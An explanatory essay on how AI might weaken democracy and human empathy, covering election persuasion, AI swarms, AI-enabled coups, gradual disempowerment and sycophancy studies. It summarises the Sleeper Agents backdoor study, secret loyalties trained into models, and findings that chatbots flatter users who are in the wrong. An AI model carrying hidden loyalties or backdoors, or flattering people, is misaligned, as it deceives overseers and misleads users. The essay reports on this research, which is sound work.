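These figures measure what campaigns produced and paid for, not whether AI changed anyone's vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If all of them had instead talked to a chatbot campaigning for the same candidate, and each had moved by 4 points on the 100-point scale, the average across all adults would have moved by about 0.3 points, falling to about 0.1 a month later. That could matter in a very close race, but the other side would have chatbots too.

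The numbers could change if campaigns start the conversations themselves. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that campaigns' chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research finding that deepfakes tend to erode confidence in elections and the media more than they change opinions of the person in the video. This loss of confidence is serious because an election settles a dispute only if the losers believe the result. But it is hard to attribute to AI, since politicians were calling elections rigged long before deepfakes existed.

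### Swarms of invented people

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, worry about AI that poses as a crowd of people. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. The paper's 22 authors include both Bostrom and Marcus, who disagree about extinction, so people evidently don't have to settle the extinction question before worrying about swarms.

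A swarm of AI accounts would start by joining many online communities and writing in the style of each. The accounts would then appear to reach the same opinion independently. Human members would see this apparent broad agreement and adjust their views, since people often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to hold it. Some would repeat the opinion, making the agreement partly real.

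This would also damage the wisdom of crowds. If 100 people estimate something independently and without a shared bias, their mistakes tend to cancel out, and the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's. If all 100 copy the same source, their average is no better than the source. Public debate can correct mistakes only when some people reach their views separately.

Schroeder and colleagues describe other uses, such as thousands of invented people harassing a journalist until she withdraws from public life. They present the harms as conditional, and the best-known earlier case offers little evidence that more posts bring more influence. In 2016 a Russian organisation ran a large Twitter operation around the American election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this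 partly to the limits of human operators, which AI would remove. But if the posts mainly reached people who already agreed with them, using AI to write more would not have helped much.

Existing operations have some features of a swarm. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and try to place almost 100 fabricated stories with news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some legitimate outlets published them. But people were still running that operation, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, concludes that the full capabilities of swarms are "emerging rather than entrenched".

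### Seizing power without needing people

Nobody can take over a country alone. They need soldiers and officials to follow orders and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of these people can refuse. In March 1920, right-wing Germans led by Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin with rebel troops. Civil servants would not cooperate, workers went on a general strike, and the new government collapsed within days. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev but failed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

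*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a protection against coups, which is that leaders need the cooperation of soldiers, analysts and administrators. If AI systems can do the work of these people, a leader no longer has to win them over. A head of state might order the armed forces to adopt systems that obey him personally, perhaps claiming that they are more efficient. A company executive might train a secret loyalty into a model, which could pass it on to the successors it helped build. Governments and armies would then eventually install systems that answered to someone else. A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

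Hubinger, who became famous in September 2026 for his warning about extinction, had earlier led *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of whether safety training removes behaviour that a model's maker has hidden in it. His team trained models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. This is some evidence that a model could be made secretly loyal to a would-be dictator, but such loyalty would be much more complex than a response to a date and would have to survive years of use in unfamiliar situations.

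The rest is prediction, since nobody has used AI to take over a state and robots cannot yet police a city. Plotters would still depend on people for electricity, repairs and chips, as Richards and colleagues pointed out a hostile machine would. But a coup needs less automation than extinction does, because the plotters only have to replace enough people that the rest cannot stop them by refusing to cooperate.

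The risk of a coup depends heavily on who else has the technology. Courts, legislatures and rival companies could use equally capable AI to look for secret loyalties in AI systems and to defend themselves, but they could not do this if one group had a large lead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend giving several overseers access to the strongest systems, testing models for secret loyalties, and training AI to refuse to help with a coup. Such a refusal would be much like a soldier refusing an illegal order, except that the people who control a model may be able to retrain it.

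### When governments stop needing their citizens

Citizens could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent, and that this need will shrink as AI takes over human work. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the argument, AI replaces workers and then economic decision-makers, culture fills with AI-produced material, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that AI runs with little democratic participation. By the end, institutions no longer serve human interests, and people lack the influence to change them.

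Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in several cases against AI companies, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that the danger comes from AI that works as intended. He argues that citizens who lose their economic importance also lose their political importance. In 2023, he notes, the American government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes. Some of the income tax falls on investments, but most of this revenue still depends on people having jobs.

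Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government gets $84 of every $100 in revenue from people's pay. A general strike that cuts this in half loses the government $42 and stops production, so it has to negotiate. Later, $80 comes from AI companies and only $20 from people's pay. The same strike now costs the government $10, and the machines keep working.

Oil offers a partial precedent. Governments funded by oil have less need to bargain with taxpayers, and several of the richest are absolute monarchies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the oil money arrives matter a great deal.

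Nobody has yet shown that citizens have lost political leverage because of AI. Butterick's evidence is mostly about expectations, such as company leaders' predictions that jobs will disappear and the rise of nearly 25% in one firm's shares after it laid off 40% of its staff and credited AI. Investors and the people selling a technology can both be wrong about what it will do.

Jedlička mainly objects that such scenarios leave out people's reactions. He criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing will probably organise, strike, sue, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. They may do so before AI can replace them, because they react to what they expect. Jedlička compares this to a bank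 run, in which customers who wrongly believe the bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

Some of this resistance has already begun, including Butterick's own lawsuits. Between 2019 and 2025, twenty-six American states passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require people to disclose it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in those states did not produce measurably less AI content overall. But the laws mostly allow honest uses, so this is not a direct test of whether they reduce deception.

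The critique makes a smooth and inevitable decline less plausible, but the worry remains. Strikes work because employers and governments need the strikers. If people resist while AI still depends on them, they may keep some control over how governments and firms use it. If they wait until AI no longer depends on them, they may have little left to withhold. Jedlička doesn't expect a peaceful outcome either. He thinks the spread of AI could bring major social conflict, which would strain democracies in a different way.

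### Institutions that hand over their judgement

Courts, universities and newspapers depend on people who know how to judge a case, test a claim or check a story. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI erodes this expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another. In a benefits office where software recommends whom to pay, for example, busy staff might approve most recommendations and gradually stop checking them. New staff would never learn to assess a claim, and nobody in the office could explain a decision when someone appealed. Colleagues would no longer need to argue about difficult cases, so they would stop noticing which rules are unfair.

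From the mid-2010s, before modern chatbots existed, the Australian government used an automated calculation, later known as Robodebt, to tell hundreds of thousands of people that they had received too much in welfare payments. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Recipients had to prove that the government was wrong. Robodebt shows that an institution can surrender its judgement even to crude arithmetic. A more capable system would make fewer mistakes, but it would also give officials a better excuse for not checking its results.

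There are smaller examples in the press. Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site that Deck also excerpted, examined several local newspapers' websites that may be using AI to write stories. One of them ran articles under the names of at least three journalists who had not written them. This case and the outlets that published Iran's invented reporters suggest that some newsrooms no longer check who is writing for them. Local newspapers had already been losing money and staff for many years, so AI may be filling a gap that those losses created.

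Hartzog and Silbey argue mainly from the way AI systems work. They do not measure how much damage AI has done to institutions as a whole, and their prediction that AI will destroy institutions goes well beyond the known cases. Institutions can also use AI without letting it make their decisions, for example by having a person decide first and then compare that decision with the software's. Busy offices may not pay for this extra work.

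Public bodies that rely on AI usually also rely on a private company. Chatbots now tell people when and where to vote, which used to be the job of election officials. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that most chatbots were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, though they were less accurate in Spanish, according to Bode and Groome. But election officials cannot control what chatbots tell voters, and Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst, described a sizeable gap in communication between officials and AI companies. A voter can complain to a county office about a wrong polling place on its website, but if the mistake comes from a chatbot, the office may have nobody to contact about it.

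The companies that build persuasive AI decide which political positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this could give those companies influence even if every campaign had equal access to the same model. Nobody has yet measured the effect of this on an election.

### Using AI to find agreement

Some experiments suggest that AI could also strengthen democracy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and offered the most promising one. Members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time,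 and the groups were less divided afterwards.

Agreeing on a paragraph is easier than agreeing on a law, and 56% is only a modest win over human mediators. Software that predicts which words people will accept is also uncomfortable, since a political campaign would pay well for the same skill. The Habermas Machine's task was different from a campaign's because it wasn't used to promote a position, and participants could send its drafts back.

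When the software engineer Takahiro Anno stood for governor of Tokyo in 2024, he used AI to answer voters' questions and collect their ideas. *Synthetic political actors* records that he came fifth of 56 candidates, but that his party, Team Mirai, won 11 seats in the lower house of Japan's parliament in 2026. Candidates who presented AI itself as the politician did much worse. AI Steve, a British candidacy built around a chatbot, received 179 votes.

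Chatbots may also correct some false beliefs. Ahmed reports that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves. The same ability to produce factual claims quickly can mislead or inform voters, depending on who instructs the chatbots and whether the claims are true.

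### Why these harms fit the extinction framing badly

Democratic decline is a slow harm, and Li and colleagues observed that slow harms give people no event to picture. Someone waiting for the moment when AI destroys democracy may never see one, because the decline can consist of small changes. An official stops checking a decision, a newspaper lays off its last court reporter, and slightly fewer people believe the result of an election.

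People are also responsible at almost every step. Iranian operatives invented the reporters, campaigns chose not to label their videos, and Australian officials sent out the debt notices. Extinction scenarios usually involve a machine that its makers cannot control, but in most of these cases the machine did what somebody wanted. Butterick coined the term "Skynet fallacy", after the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, for using science fiction as a guide to AI and so overlooking dull, gradual risks. After the 2023 statement on extinction, an essay in The Nation argued that the real threat was the technology industry, whose contempt for democracy predated its chatbots. It quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that companies should set the limits on AI because nobody in government could get it right. That is a good reason to distrust the industry, but it isn't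 evidence about whether a superintelligent machine could escape, and both dangers could be real.

People can undo some of the damage. Australians challenged Robodebt in court, the government conceded that it was unlawful and repaid the money, and a royal commission investigated the scheme. In Poland, the Law and Justice party spent eight years weakening the courts' independence before voters removed it from government in 2023. Its successors have found that repairing the courts is much harder than damaging them was, and no remedy can restore the years people lost to a false debt or an unfair trial.

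An AI-assisted coup would fit the extinction framing better, because it could be sudden. It might also be permanent, if machines had replaced the soldiers and officials who could refuse to support it. It would then meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, even though everyone had survived.

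## How could AI weaken human empathy?

Psychologists use the word "empathy" for three capacities that people often confuse. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe them as sharing another person's feelings, understanding that person's point of view, and caring enough to want to help. Suppose a woman comes back to work after her father's death. One colleague feels sad when he sees her, another works out that she would rather not talk about it, and another takes over her afternoon shift. The same person might do all of this, but someone can also have one capacity without another. A good con artist understands his victims very well but doesn't care about them, and a good nurse can care about a patient without feeling the patient's pain.

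AI could therefore weaken one capacity without affecting the others. People might replace demanding friends with an undemanding machine, hear from a chatbot that they are right in every quarrel, lose practice at noticing what others need, or come to see people as machine-like.

### How psychologists measure empathy

The most common measure of empathy is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire that the psychologist Mark Davis developed around 1980. Respondents mark how well each of 28 statements describes them. Seven statements concern perspective taking, and seven concern sympathy for people in trouble, which Davis called empathic concern. The rest cover how upset people get in emergencies and how easily they imagine themselves as characters in stories. The questionnaire's weakness is that respondents rate themselves, and people who never notice others' feelings may be unaware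 that they don't.

Other researchers test how accurately people judge what someone else feels. They film someone talking about a difficult experience, ask a participant to guess what the speaker felt at each moment, and compare the guesses with the speaker's own account. Others look at behaviour, such as whether people give money or time to a stranger.

Most experiments on AI and relationships use none of these measures. They track loneliness, time spent with other people, satisfaction with that time, or willingness to apologise. These matter, but they are not empathy, since how lonely or sociable people are doesn't determine how empathetic they are.

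### Company that asks for nothing

Friends get tired, take offence and have troubles of their own, so keeping a friend means working out what that person feels. A chatbot is available at any hour and needs nothing in return. The sociologist Sherry Turkle has warned for years that people may come to prefer such company. For her worry to come true, talking to machines would have to reduce the time people spend with one another, and that loss would have to make them worse at understanding or caring about others. Researchers have tested only the first of these effects in any depth.

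*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

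People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for where they started. This does not prove that heavy use isolates people, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more. The associations were also small (coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale and −0.05 for socialising on a scale of 0 to 5). The best predictor of people's loneliness at the end was their loneliness at the start.

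Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendlier machine has a stronger effect. They adjusted a language model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have emotions and showed interest in a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who had talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less.

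None of this had a discernible effect on loneliness or social connection, which the researchers combined into one score. The only difference in health they found was that participants assigned to discuss their feelings finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed British government policy. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

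A few minutes a day may be too little to change anyone's social life, particularly among people who already use AI for much longer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of taking AI away in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked more than thirty AI services in their browsers for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. The effect on loneliness was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the two-week group would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the block ended, at 0.16 standard deviations.

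Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. For 84% of them, the most frequent use was work or another practical task, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. So a chatbot may take a friend's place without imitating one, just by answering the questions that used to give people a reason to talk.

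This is the best evidence so far for the first step, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. General wellbeing did not improve, and about 42% of the comments from people who had given up AI for two weeks described little or no change in their social lives.

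Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. In the second survey, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. However, the researchers measured all of this in the same survey and did not assign people to use the service, so the isolation may have come before the chatbot use.

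Chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warm versions of the model improved people's mood after each conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month and never led to better health. People with plenty of friends may lose out if they talk to a chatbot instead, but for people with nobody to call in the middle of the night, the alternative is often no conversation at all.

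### Flattery in a quarrel

"Sycophancy" is AI developers' word for a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them whether or not they deserve it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is using a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts whose writers the voters had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

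They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. People who received flattery were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or put things right in the imagined disputes, and 10% less willing in the real ones, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

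The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. People's willingness to make up with the other person did not depend on whether they believed the reply came from a human or a machine. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that wants returning customers has a reason to keep the flattery.

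These experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval, so it is hard to know how far flattery made people stubborn and how far criticism made them sorry. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by using a second model to strip approving language from its replies. They had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either the neutral version or a flattering one. The flattering version neither made people blame the other person more nor reduced their perspective taking. The perspective-taking measure is the most direct test of an empathic capacity in any of these experiments, though it followed only a single conversation.

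A longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues found a different effect. In their main trial, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging one, about matters such as whether to end a friendship. People who used the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them, but they now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem.

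*Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026) proposes the general hypothesis that regular use of empathetic chatbots makes genuine but flawed human empathy less satisfying over time. The drop in satisfaction is early support for this hypothesis, but it was 0.19 points on an exploratory measure. The researchers had also designed the conversations around unwise decisions, where flattery was likely to do the most harm.

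Unlike most of the other problems in this section, sycophancy is something companies can reduce in their chatbots, but customers may prefer to be flattered. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 55% chose to keep talking to the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, though they did not think its advice was more useful.

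### Losing practice in moral attention

When factories mechanised, machines took over the difficult parts of many crafts, and later workers never learned them. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that something similar could happen to moral skills. People learn to be considerate by practice. They notice that somebody is upset, decide whether to speak or keep quiet, and see from the response whether they were right. In earlier work on robots that look after the elderly, she pointed out that when a machine takes over the burden of care, the family also loses chances to learn how to care.

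A chatbot can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose a man asks one to write a condolence letter to a friend. The letter may be better than his own would have been, but he hasn't had to think about what the person who died meant to his friend, or which memories would comfort him and which would hurt. One letter hardly matters, but it might matter if a teenager has a chatbot write every apology and awkward message for ten years.

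Nobody has run the years-long study of people's moral skills that would test this. The nearest evidence comes from technical work. In a 2025 study of Polish hospitals, doctors who had become used to AI assistance with colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before the hospitals introduced AI. This suggests that a trained skill can fade within months, although the study was not a randomised trial. But doctors look for growths only at work, whereas most people practise noticing moods every day with family, flatmates or neighbours.

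Vallor's title also mentions upskilling, and there is some evidence for that too. Ashish Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave AI suggestions to volunteers on an online mental health forum as they wrote to people in distress. Their replies were about 20% more empathetic than those of volunteers who wrote without AI. The improvement would count as a gain in skill only if it lasted after the volunteers stopped using the software.

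### Seeing people as machines

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people who get used to treating machines as human may begin to treat humans as machines, a habit they call mechanomorphism. If a program can offer sympathy, people may start to see sympathy as a kind of output, and a tired shop assistant as a machine that produces it less well.

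Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill tested a version of this idea in experiments reported in *AI-induced dehumanization* (2025). Participants who saw machines with apparent social and emotional abilities thought of the machines as more human and of people as less so. They also became more willing to accept poor treatment of employees. Machines with abilities far outside the human range did not have this effect.

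Other experiments found the opposite effect. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray (2020) found that people who had been thinking about robot workers showed less prejudice towards people of other races and religions, apparently because differences between humans look small compared with the difference between humans and robots. Both sets of experiments measured attitudes in a single session. Their results may both be right, since the earlier experiments involved machines that seemed to have feelings, while these involved machines as a separate group.

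The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues supports only the first half of the mechanism. Talking to the warmer versions moved people about 14 points, on a 100-point scale, towards seeing their chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. It also made them about 5 points more inclined to believe AI is conscious. The researchers did not test whether they then thought less of human beings.

### When the machine seems kinder

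People may keep turning to chatbots for sympathy instead of to one another because chatbots are very good at expressing it, at least in writing. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 studies that compared ChatGPT's replies with those of doctors and other clinicians. Raters judged ChatGPT's replies more empathetic by the equivalent of about two points on a ten-point scale. But the studies used only text, which leaves out a doctor's voice and face, and the raters were standing in for the patients.

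Busy doctors may be a weak comparison group. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also compared ChatGPT with trained volunteers from a Canadian crisis line. Raters gave the AI replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. The AI's lead was 0.83 points when raters did not know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did, so knowing the source cut the lead by more than half.

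These people were onlookers, but people who want sympathy for themselves seem to care more about where it comes from. Wenger and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between a reply from a human and one from AI. In the first three experiments, people picked the human between 57% and 62% of the time. When they picked AI, though, they rated its replies higher, by almost a point out of seven when the human replies were ordinary and by about 0.2 points when they were specially selected. They also thought the AI had put in more effort. In an earlier study that Wenger and colleagues describe, people felt better understood after AI-written replies, but less so if the researchers had told them a machine wrote them.

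All of these experiments are about receiving empathy, and none measures whether anyone has become less able to give it. Kind words from a machine are a real benefit to people who would otherwise get none. But the better the machine is at offering them, the more tempting it becomes as a replacement for a friend, so the same results make the worry about undemanding company more plausible.

AI may also do harm without reducing people's capacity for empathy. In another study that Wenger and colleagues summarise, people found a human's reply less empathetic the more they suspected that AI had edited it. If everyone knows that chatbots write condolence letters, a man who spends an evening writing his own may get less credit for it, and his friend may take less comfort from it.

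### From weeks to generations

The longest series of data on empathy gives good reason not to extend these small effects over a lifetime. In 2011 the psychologist Sara Konrath and colleagues combined 72 samples of American students, almost 14,000 in all, who had filled in Davis's questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Empathic concern and perspective taking had both fallen, most steeply after 2000. Many commentators blamed the internet and concluded that a colder generation was growing up.

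When Konrath and colleagues extended the series to 2018, they found that both capacities had been rising since about 2008, reversing much of the earlier decline. Scores rose while smartphones and social media were becoming a large part of students' lives, so a forecast based on the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong. The recovery doesn't show that phones made students kinder. The samples contain different students each year, and what changed may partly be how young people like to describe themselves. The data also stop before ChatGPT existed, so they contain no information about AI.

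Experiments lasting from a single conversation to about a month show that AI use can change people's contact with others, their satisfaction with that contact and their willingness to apologise. They have not shown that AI use makes anyone less capable of empathy, so the idea that it will produce a less empathetic generation is an inference.

| Possible effect | Longest relevant study | Result |
|---|---|---|
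| Less contact with other people | Two weeks without AI; a one-year survey | A small effect in the experiment; the survey is consistent with it but cannot establish the cause |
| Less satisfaction with human company | Three weeks of flattering AI | A small effect |
| Less willingness to repair a quarrel | One conversation | A clear effect compared with critical AI |
| Weaker perspective taking | One conversation | No effect compared with neutral AI |
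| Seeing people as machine-like | Single sessions | Results in both directions |
| Loss of moral skill | None | Inference from other skills |
| A less empathetic generation | None | Inference |

Small effects could build up, or they could fade, as the appeal of the warm chatbots did. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such effects may add up to something serious across hundreds of millions of users. The effects will get harder to measure, because researchers need to compare AI users with people who don't use AI, and Zhao and colleagues point out that there are fewer of those people every year. Temporary bans like theirs may soon be the only practical kind of experiment, but they can't show what a twenty-year-old who grew up with AI would have been like without it.

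### Does democracy need empathy?

People who raise this worry along with the one about democracy usually think the two are connected. In *Not for Profit* (2010), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that citizens whose votes affect one another's lives must be able to imagine those lives. Someone who has never needed a wheelchair, for example, still votes on whether the town should pay for ramps. *On Becoming Human* (Zubizarreta-Ada, 2025) describes how this works in citizens' assemblies, where facilitators repeat what a speaker has said and ask whether they understood it correctly. People who feel understood find it easier to listen to others.

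Experimental evidence from outside assemblies gives this some support. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) studied canvassers in Miami who asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to think about transgender people with that experience in mind. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. A flattering chatbot might have the opposite effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people with more extreme political views.

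The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that empathy is a poor guide to public decisions. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He retells an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Participants who had tried to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more. A government that made decisions this way would help the people who aroused the most sympathy, even if others needed help more.

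*How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization* (2020), by Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland, applies the objection to party politics. In a national survey, Americans who scored higher on empathic concern showed a larger gap between their feelings about their own party and the other one. The researchers then had students read about a campus protest against a political speaker. When the speaker came from the opposing party, the more empathetic students sympathized with their own side, whom they saw as the victims. They were more eager to stop the speech and took more pleasure in an injury to a bystander who had wanted to hear it.

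Distinguishing the three capacities resolves some of this disagreement. Bloom mainly criticizes the sharing of feelings, and recommends a cooler compassion instead. Simas and colleagues measured concern. The case for empathy in assemblies depends mostly on perspective taking, which citizens can practise on people they dislike. AI would therefore matter a good deal to democracy if it made people worse at seeing an opponent's point of view, but much less if it only weakened their feelings for their own party, which might even help.

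Democracies also have institutions for when sympathy fails. A court is supposed to protect a defendant whom everybody hates, and an election counts the votes of people whom nobody has tried to understand. These institutions work better when citizens are considerate, but they can work without it. Students can apparently become more empathetic while a country's politics gets angrier. American students' empathy scores rose between 2008 and 2018, and over the same decade Americans came to dislike the opposing party more. Students are a small part of the electorate, though, so the two trends may have little to do with each other.

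## How have other critics of technology described its harms?

Long before anyone built a convincing chatbot, critics worried that machines would damage democracy and human relationships. Many of them wrote during the Cold War, when nuclear weapons had made extinction a practical possibility, so they had to work out how survival related to the other things they cared about. They disagreed about what technology harms, how the harm happens, who is to blame and what to do about it.

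### Machines and obedience

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, the American historian Lewis Mumford (1964) divided technology into two traditions. Democratic technics are small in scale and stay under the control of the farmer or craftsman who uses them. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into armies of labourers, soldiers and clerks, which Mumford regarded as machines with human parts.

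The machine's great weakness was that its human parts could disobey. He thought automation had finally removed this weakness by replacing people who might have purposes of their own. Sixty years later, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument about AI-enabled coups rests on the same observation.

Mumford also thought free people put up with such a system because it offers them a "magnificent bribe". It distributes food, transport, medicine and entertainment more widely than any earlier system did, and in return people take what it provides on its terms. He admired many of these goods. He didn't blame a tyrant, because he thought the managers and scientists were trapped by the organisation they had built. He proposed cutting the system back until people could direct it again, even if it then produced less. For example, he wanted planners to redesign cities for walkers, and mothers to take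 back the initiative in childbirth from hospital routine.

He traced both extermination and the loss of democracy to the same compulsion to keep expanding the system. He wrote that the system might "exterminate us to provide national security" before anyone could enjoy its promised benefits.

The political theorist Langdon Winner made this thesis more precise in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), arguing that some technologies have political effects because of how people designed them. The mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers, saved five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of California tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Winner blamed university research that had long suited large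 agricultural businesses, not a plot against small farmers.

Other technologies leave much less choice, Winner argued. As long as an atom bomb exists, someone has to keep it under a strict chain of command, even in a democracy. He worried that this kind of control would spread to the rest of the state. For example, if power stations used recycled plutonium as fuel, terrorists might steal it, which would give the government a good reason to vet workers, tap telephones and recruit informers. After a theft, it might take drastic measures across the country to get the plutonium back. Officials could do all this without disliking civil liberties, because each measure would be a sensible response to a danger that an earlier decision had created. Winner therefore thought people had the most freedom to choose before they built a technology.

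Butterick applies this argument to AI and calls it an inherently political technology. That is probably too simple, since Winner himself allowed that one system can be flexible in some respects and rigid in others. A model that its makers believe could kill millions needs guards, while a small model that runs on a home computer does not. Anyone who compares AI with nuclear weapons should expect to be asked who would command those guards.

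Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, described a gentler kind of control in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Companies such as Google collect more data about people's behaviour than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do next and sell the predictions to advertisers. More reliable predictions are worth more, and the most reliable way to predict what people will do is to influence it. Her best example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around looking for imaginary creatures. While the players had fun, the game led them to businesses that had paid for customers.

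Zuboff distinguishes companies' power over people's behavior from totalitarian rule, because the companies don't care what people believe as long as they behave predictably. She thinks this power takes away people's ability to decide their own future. She blames particular companies and the governments that allow it, and wants laws against the trade in predictions.

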